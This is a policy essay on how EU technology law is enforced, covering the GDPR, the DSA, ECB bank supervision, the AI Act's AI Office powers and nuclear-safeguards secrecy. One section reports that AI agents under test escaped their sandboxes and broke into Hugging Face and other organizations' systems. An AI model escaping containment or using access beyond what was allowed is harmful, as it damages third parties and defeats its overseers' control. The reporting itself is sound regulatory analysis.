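The burden of proof differs too. The Commission had to show a breach to fine X for its blue checkmark, whereas the IAEA's board can report a state because inspectors are unable to verify that no material is missing. The closest equivalent in the DSA is the fine for withholding information or refusing an inspection, which the Commission can impose without proving any other breach.

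## Brussels or the member states: who enforces technology law

EURATOM's inspectors can enter a fuel plant in any member state on the Commission's authority. In most other areas of regulation, the EU writes common rules and national authorities enforce them with their own budgets and procedures. The Commission's cases against X and TikTok are a fairly recent exception.

The AI Act gives some enforcement tasks to the Commission and others to the member states. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is little experience with this division yet. Privacy, platform and banking law each divide the work differently and have done so for longer.

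### A lead authority in Dublin

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. National authorities enforce it, with a "one-stop shop" for companies that operate in several countries. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office becomes the "lead" and runs the case on behalf of the others, so the company deals with one regulator instead of 27.

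Suppose a woman in Vienna complains to Austria's data protection authority about Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Austrians pass the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish reject an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

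Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also run their European business from Ireland. A country with little more than 1% of the EU's population therefore leads the privacy cases against most of the largest technology companies.

An Austrian complained about Facebook on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's data protection authority took almost three and a half years to produce a draft decision, which accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a fine of at most €36 million. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board rejected Meta's argument. The Irish authority issued its final decision, with a fine of €210 million, at the end of 2022, four years and seven months after the complaint.

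The Board also forced higher fines in other Irish cases. WhatsApp was fined €225 million, up from a proposed maximum of €50 million. Meta was fined €1.2 billion in a case about data transfers to the United States, for which the Irish regulator had proposed no fine.

The dispute procedure is a good remedy for a lenient draft decision, but the other authorities can't vote until they have a draft. In the Facebook case, they received one only after nearly three quarters of the case's duration had passed. The Board also told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's data use more widely. The authority went to court instead, and lost in January 2025.

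Ireland can act firmly. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million without a vote by the Board. Observers disagree about why cross-border cases take so long. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the delays to differences between the authorities' procedures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also mentions criticism that some authorities are short of resources and apply the law inconsistently.

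A reform that came into force in January 2026 deals mainly with procedure. It sets common criteria for the admissibility of complaints. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* explains that, until now, a complaint could be admissible in one country and inadmissible in another. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the authority that receives a complaint must send it to the presumed lead within six weeks, and if authorities disagree about who leads, the Board decides. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, or 27 in the most complex cases. The Irish draft on Facebook would have missed the 27-month deadline by about a year.

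The reform covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to another law firm, Matheson. It keeps the lead authority but gives it no more investigators, so an overloaded regulator could meet a deadline by investigating less.

### Central supervision for the largest platforms

The DSA keeps a version of the one-stop shop for ordinary platforms but not for the largest. The Commission alone enforces the largest platforms' duties on systemic risk. For their other duties, such as handling complaints, the national authority can also act as long as the Commission hasn't opened its own case.

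Each state names a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the smaller platforms based there, receives complaints and represents the state on the DSA's advisory board. Ireland named its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Ireland still supervises many platforms, but it no longer decides alone how fast a case against Meta moves.

The Commission fined X about two years after opening its case, less than half the time the Facebook complaint took. This is only weak evidence that central enforcement is faster, because the fine covered faults that anyone could see, while the Facebook case depended on a disputed point of law. Christoph also points out that the Commission's DSA team had years of experience with competition cases and a larger staff than the AI Office has.

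National enforcement started slowly. States had until February 2024 to appoint their coordinators. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court because they had not appointed a coordinator or had not given it the powers it needed.

### Mixed teams for large banks

Bank supervision in the euro countries combines the two levels more closely. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the "significant" banks, mainly those with more than €30 billion in assets. There are a little over 110 of them, and they hold more than 80% of the banking assets in the participating countries. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

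Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team. For a large Spanish bank, the team would include ECB staff in Frankfurt, supervisors from the Bank of Spain and perhaps others from countries where the bank has subsidiaries. An ECB official, usually from outside the bank's home country, leads the team and moves to another bank after a few years. The team examines the bank and proposes measures, and the ECB decides whether to adopt them.

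This helps the ECB apply national law, which it must do because many EU banking rules are directives that each state writes into its own law. Spanish supervisors know the Spanish version and can read the bank's files, but they can't go easy on the bank by themselves because colleagues from elsewhere see the same files.

The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that national authorities supplied most of the staff for the ECB's on-site inspections, which left the ECB with limited control over the size and skills of its teams.

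A mixed team also doesn't help with matters the states have kept for themselves. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank, of large-scale money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The ECB had supervised ABLV directly for more than three years, but checking for money laundering was Latvia's job. The EU has since created an anti-money-laundering authority, which will supervise some high-risk firms directly from 2028.

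### Models in Brussels, most products in the capitals

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products that use AI. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this arrangement a hybrid and reports researchers' concern that the national part still dominates and could lead to uneven enforcement.

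A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into this division, because the same company often makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. The original Article 75 of the *EU AI Act* gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" such systems but didn't expressly exclude national authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for them. It also gives the Office this exclusive role when two companies in the same group make the model and the system, and for AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, and the new division has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

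| Example | Supervisor since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office, under Article 88 |
| A chatbot from the company that made the model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant built into a very large platform | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a software firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A medical device with AI, even if one company made both the model and the device | National authority |
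| A control system for a power grid, even if one company made both the model and the system | National authority |
| A system that a police force provides | National authority |

The users of a system mostly stay under national supervision. If a bank uses OpenAI's chatbot to answer its customers, OpenAI is responsible to the AI Office for the chatbot, and the bank is responsible to its national authority for how it uses the chatbot.

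National authorities must help the AI Office when it needs them, including with inspections on their territory. The Office must notify them before it takes a system off their market. It also forwards reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authority in the provider's country. The Office and the national authorities cooperate case by case and have no permanent joint teams like those that supervise banks.

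A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it won't. If it won't, the amending law gives the authority no equivalent of the GDPR's binding vote, through which other regulators could correct the Irish regulator once it had produced a draft decision. The European AI Board, where the member states sit, can advise the Office but can't overrule it.

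The division also leaves overlaps. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities enforce it for some systems and the AI Office for others. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used the DSA to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. According to the preamble to the amending law, the Commission can use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

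### Eleven states out of 27

States had to designate their AI authorities by 2 August 2025. A month later, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) counted seven that had done so, and in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries. In the latest count, from November, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico, found that 16 states had still not met the requirement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary had no authority, and ten others had made only provisional decisions that needed formal approval.

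That leaves 11 states with a formally designated authority, 15 months after the deadline. Fewer of these authorities may be working, because a ministry can name an agency before hiring anyone who understands AI. The Commission can start legal proceedings against the other states, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to.

For now, the delay is less harmful than it looks, because most rules on high-risk systems, which will make up much of the national authorities' work, don't apply until December 2027. But some bans and transparency rules already apply, and Austria currently has no AI authority to enforce them against a company in Vienna.

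### What each level does better

Expertise is the most convincing reason to centralize the supervision of AI models. Few people can test a frontier model, and AI companies pay them well. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Divided among 27 states, that would be one or two people each. The EU has also appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists to support both EU and national regulators, so the states can get some expert help without hiring their own specialists (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

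Concentrating the experts also creates a bottleneck, as the GDPR did in Dublin. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amending law promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. This income is less reliable than the yearly fees that large platforms pay the Commission and banks pay the ECB, because it depends on finding violations.

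Equal treatment is another argument for central enforcement, and the GDPR provides fairly good evidence for it. Irish and other regulators looked at the same conduct by Meta under the same law and disagreed about whether it was legal and how large the fine should be. A single enforcer avoids such disagreements, though it can still be inconsistent, as the Commission was when it punished Advanced Nuclear Fuels much more harshly than Enusa.

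The third argument for Brussels is that a national regulator may protect companies that bring its country jobs and taxes. Ireland's delays fit this suspicion, but a shortage of staff could also have caused them. American banking offers a cleaner test, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. There was no sign that the state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks, but they seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which suggests that a local regulator can be too lenient even when it means well.

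The Commission has interests of its own, however. The EU plans to support seven large AI computing centers through a €30 billion investment programme, so it is promoting the industry that the AI Office supervises. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has sided with X against the Commission. If one institution makes all the decisions, a foreign government that wants lenient treatment for its companies has to pressure only that institution.

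Local access is the best argument for involving the states, and the EU has accepted it in practice. The ECB needs national staff in its teams, and the AI Office can call on national authorities for inspections. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national authority must assist. Local access matters more for inspecting a data center in Spain, where someone has to enter the site and read the electricity bills, than for inspecting models. Most of the leading model developers are American, and an official in Madrid is hardly closer to their engineers than one in Brussels.

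The argument from legal tradition is weaker. Euronews (2025) reported that states had chosen or were considering different kinds of regulator, including a new agency in Spain, the telecoms and energy regulator in Germany and the privacy authority in the Netherlands. Each choice may make sense at home. An existing regulator, for example, already has staff and knows the courts. But lawyers blame differences in national procedure for the GDPR's delays, and the EU has just spent several years writing a regulation to reduce those differences.

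Political consent is harder to judge from outside. The exceptions in the amending law suggest which powers the states want to keep. They gave up oversight of chatbots and platforms but kept policing, border control, courts and the supervision of financial institutions. Still, some governments would like to give up more. Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, thinks the EU should have a central AI oversight authority, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Estonia is late in setting up national oversight, so she may partly be hoping to avoid the work. But a country of 1.4 million people has good reason to doubt that it can find enough AI inspectors.

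### Export licences for chips

The states have kept more control over exports that affect national security, which include the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. A 2021 EU regulation contains a common list of "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that need an export licence. The EU added advanced computing chips and more chipmaking equipment to that list in November 2025. But a company applies for the licence in the country where it is based, and that country's government decides whether to grant it.

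Before approving an export, the government must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one. If so, it must consult that state but can still approve the export. This is much weaker than the GDPR's procedure, in which the other authorities can outvote the lead authority.

A state can also impose controls beyond the common list. The most important example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. In September 2023, after pressure from the United States, the Dutch government began to require export licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines. The other member states had no vote, although such Dutch decisions affect chip production worldwide.

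The AI Office can therefore supervise a model but has no say over where the chips that could train the next one go. Similarly, the ECB supervised the bank ABLV but left the money laundering checks to Latvia.

Centralizing the licences would fill only part of this gap, because an export licence records a chip only when it leaves the EU. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Sweden doesn't need one, and neither does a chip that later moves from Sweden to Spain. EURATOM's accounts record both kinds of movement for plutonium. To count Europe's AI chips, an inspector would have to ask up to 27 governments about the chips that had left and the companies about the rest.

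## The EU AI Office: what it can demand from model developers

EU governments learn little from export licences about who is using AI chips inside the EU. The AI Act requires developers themselves to state how much computing power they used to train a model. That figure largely determines which duties a developer has and whether it must contact the AI Office on its own initiative.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

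The Act measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video.

Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 92*, covers risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread through the products that other companies build on the model.

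A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same text needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. The Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a developer can't stay below the line by splitting the work into stages.

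Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so they usually know before the run ends that it will reach the threshold. This duty is a little like EURATOM's rule that operators must declare the design of a new reactor early.

The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it performs unusually well or has very many users, and it can change the threshold.

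The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used in training rather than how dangerous a model is. Better data or methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and some models also use a lot of compute to answer questions, which the threshold does not count. The AI Office can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if it hears about them.

### What developers record and what they report

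Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation covering the model's design, training data, training compute and time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this unless they pose systemic risk. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

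The AI Office gets a model's technical documentation only if it asks, so it has to know which model to ask about. EURATOM, by contrast, receives accounts from nuclear operators every month and can notice when one is missing.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission expects these developers to address large-scale harm from chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model.

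Independent experts turned these duties into a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed, but Meta has not. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

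Companies that sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a framework explaining how they assess risks and when they take which precautions. By the time they release a model, they also send a report on their tests, the results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
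| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that companies still partly set the definitions. A developer decides what counts as "safe", which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Facebook's audits under the Digital Services Act had the same weakness, because Facebook chose what "undue delay" meant. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices for every developer to fill in, without rules on how to choose. This would make the reports easier to compare, but the Office would still need its own tests to tell whether a choice was bad.

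### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a company sells a model above the threshold in the EU, and outside researchers find signs that it can plan attacks on power grids.

The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The Office then informs the member states' AI Board and decides whether to act, so the panel can't force an investigation.

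The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs. The Office can talk to the company first, and Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with such "technical compliance dialogues".

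Article 92 lets the Commission, after consulting the Board, evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to include the model's weights (the trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it is running. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. In the power grid case, the evaluators could therefore ask for internal access to find out what the model can do without its usual safeguards.

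The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do. This rule is sensible because a developer that saw the test questions could train the model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, whereas online platforms pick their own auditors under the Digital Services Act. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership and any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but must give reasons.

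If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce that risk. The Commission can also require the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A company might contest this power in court, because the Act has no article on interim measures for models and tasks the Commission only with settling the details of evaluations and proceedings.

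Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. They must be given reasons for each measure and normally have at least ten working days to respond. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not show the confidential parts to the developer.

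Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, so a developer that refuses an evaluation risks as large a fine as one that breaks the safety rules. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, sets a much lower fine for refusing an inspection than for the breach the inspection might have revealed. Christoph also gives a 1% ceiling for refusing information or access under the AI Act, but that figure comes from Article 99 and concerns false information about AI systems, as the law firm account in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

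The Commission has five years after the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can review the decision.

### No right to enter a model developer's premises

Under Articles 90 to 94, the AI Office can demand a model's weights and source code, but it has no right to enter any building to investigate the model, including the developer's offices and the data center where it was trained.

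The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, created a power of entry, but only for AI systems that the Office alone supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made its underlying model. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If anyone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

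| Power | AI Office: model | AI Office: chatbot by the same company | EURATOM: nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the object itself | Yes, including weights and code | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff on site | No | Yes | Yes |

The Office might learn about a model while inspecting a chatbot. The EU allows it to use that information for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. But under the amending law's preamble, the Office should not use one power to get around the limits of a related one, so an inspection that used the chatbot as a pretext would probably be challenged in court.

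Even this power wouldn't reach most training runs. It applies only to the company's own premises in the EU, while the leading developers are mostly American and often rent their computers. The implementing regulation also grants access to hosting infrastructure, but this appears to mean technical access to the machines that run the finished model, which may not be the ones that trained it. Article 91 applies to developers, not to the companies that rent them chips.

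The Office has no licensing power either. Article 92 does not provide for evaluating a model before its release in the EU, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports, to the contrary, that the Commission can demand a pre-release evaluation.

### Models outside the Act

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that also sells the same model commercially still has to follow the rules for that model, but the Office can't supervise a defence ministry's use of its own copy.

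Research before release is also exempt. Under the Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), the definition shouldn't cover models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The duties apply once the developer releases the model. The early notification at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore less useful than it looks, because a company that doesn't plan to release a model in Europe doesn't have to notify anyone of the training run.

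A developer could also keep a model for itself. The preamble treats a model as on the market if the company builds it into a product it sells. It makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used its most capable model only to help design the next one might rely on that exception. The Commission could reply that this work is essential to the company's products, but that would stretch the wording.

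Finally, the Act covers developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Californian company that stays out of that market doesn't have to comply. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company sells a product there that uses the model, the second company takes on the developer's duties. It may find them hard to fulfil, since it didn't train the model and may not know how much compute training it took.

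### Requests for information since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and he had good reason to know because his firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably when the requests became public, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about them that weekend.

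The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, had received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some questions concerned security, external testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

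The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies had to answer. For AI systems, the Act lets companies leave a simple request unanswered. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't mention that option, and Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing an information request is itself punishable. The companies replied, so nobody has had to settle the question.

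The requests followed several accidents over the summer. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents based on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' systems.

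On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and spoke about these incidents, along with others at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organizations. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx, citing that report, writes that the Commission found the companies' voluntary statements inadequate.

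Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Commission won't enforce the rules during the test phase, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

That is a reasonable aim but a weak reading of the law. The Act's definition depends on whether a developer has placed the model on the market, and a developer hasn't done so just because the model escaped. But the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet. It would have a stronger case if the model were already on sale in the EU, because the duty to report serious incidents would then clearly apply.

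On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

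Several news reports, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), called this an investigation. But in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. By early December, no Article 92 evaluation, formal proceedings or fine against a model developer had become public, nor had any refusal to cooperate.

The Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without using Article 92. It had asked for access for months, and The Next Web reports that the company agreed in June, when the Office couldn't yet compel it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU had obtained access after a delay of about three months. Since August, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, which should shorten such negotiations.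 The episode doesn't show whether the Office can test a model well once it has access.

### Staff, outside testers and critics

Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030, more than four times the 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began. The figures aren't directly comparable, because other units also work on these models, but the gap is large. EURATOM's inspectorate in 2016 was several times the size of the evaluation unit, even though nuclear technology changes much more slowly than AI.

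In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in evaluating dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators able to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. Many qualified people have worked for the developers, so the rule about recent contracts may force the Commission to choose between an experienced evaluator and a clearly independent one.

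The Office has been adding other sources of information. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, because an employee may know about a training run or an incident that the company hasn't reported. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also setting up secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it.

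Christoph worries that the Office may collect paperwork that satisfies the law without providing useful safety information. Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager interviewed by Help Net Security, doubts that the Act will change much. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams would be more likely to hear about incidents before the press did. But the Act does not give the Office the right to station anyone there, so the plan would need the companies' consent or a new law.

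Virkkunen replies that the EU has sufficient tools. She says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and points to the scientific panel's advice and to guidance for companies on how to test their models and how long this takes. In Dublin in October, she blamed competition between developers, which leaves too little time and money for testing, and said the Act already requires companies to keep their systems under control.

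Her answer is convincing for models on the European market, where the Office can demand almost everything the developer's staff can see. It is less convincing for models in testing, since the Commission's official said the rules don't apply then unless something escapes.

The first large fine for an American model developer could also prompt the United States to threaten tariffs. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

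## Passing company secrets from a regional regulator to a global inspectorate

The AI Office can demand a model's weights, source code and training records, but it can't simply forward them to inspectors working under a global agreement. Developers hand over this data so that the Office can enforce the AI Act, and EU law generally lets an authority use confidential business data only for the purpose for which it was collected. Passing the data to another body ("onward transfer") therefore needs its own legal basis. The restriction applies even within the Commission, which can use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees.

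Without any data, a global inspectorate could not check anything the EU AI Office told it. EURATOM and ABACC regularly send the IAEA information about plants whose operators have secrets to protect, so they too had to find a way to share data without exposing those secrets.

### Secrecy in the nuclear agreements

EURATOM may pass on what operators tell it because Article 8 of the 1973 agreement obliges it to give the IAEA information about nuclear material and the plant features that matter for safeguards. Both inspectorates also use the data for much the same purpose, to check for diversion.

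In return, the IAEA accepted restrictions, set out in the text it published. It may require only the minimum information it needs. Article 6 forbids it to pass what it learns to "any State, organisation or person", with narrow exceptions. It can give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It can publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the board decides to and the states concerned or EURATOM agree.

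Under Article 8(c), the IAEA must be prepared to examine the most sensitive designs on EURATOM's premises if EURATOM asks. The documents need not go to Vienna as long as they remain readily available for another look. That way, an inspector who later finds an unexpected pipe can go back and check whether it was on the drawing.

The secrecy clause in the Quadripartite Agreement is almost identical to EURATOM's. Article 7(c) makes the same arrangement for sensitive designs, except that Argentina or Brazil makes the request, not ABACC. The agreement also mentions the IAEA's duty to preserve technological secrets, which the corresponding EURATOM article does not. Brazil put panels around its centrifuges at Resende to protect such secrets.

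Reading designs locally does little harm to the IAEA's independence because inspectors can then visit the plant and compare the building with the drawing. They use the drawing to decide where to look and rely on their own measurements as evidence.

### Leaks from the IAEA

The exception for the board has proved a weak point. The board has 35 member governments. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said in Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* (2020) that the agency posts its confidential reports on an internal site open to all its member states.

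Some of these reports become public almost immediately. TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* reports that in June 2020 Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that news agencies had published excerpts from a report on Iran minutes after the board received it. He blamed individual member states, not the IAEA's staff, according to Iran News Daily's *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous*. The Associated Press again saw a confidential report on 13 November 2026, the day the IAEA circulated it. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) published details, including that the IAEA didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

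Leaks to the inspected country are more damaging, because the country learns what the inspectors suspect. Norman and Rasmussen (2022), in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, describe documents showing that Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials annotated the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. Israeli intelligence, which is not a neutral source, acquired the documents in 2018.

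The IAEA later made a similar accusation itself, in a report of 31 May 2025 quoted in NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. It claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and warned that this could undermine its work there. Iran's reply, which the agency published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), doesn't mention the documents, but it says one paragraph of an IAEA report also dated 31 May is slander and demands that the agency withdraw the accusations in it.

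Press leaks have given Iran an argument for telling inspectors less. By December 2020 it had asked the IAEA to put less detail in its reports, which would protect Iran's secrets but give other governments less evidence to judge. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* reports that in March 2026 Iran objected even to the agency's head speaking publicly about where Iran's nuclear material and facilities were. Iran has also claimed to the IAEA's board that earlier breaches of confidentiality helped saboteurs attack its plants, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. Leaks can't explain most of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors in 2026, which it blamed mainly on American threats to attack.

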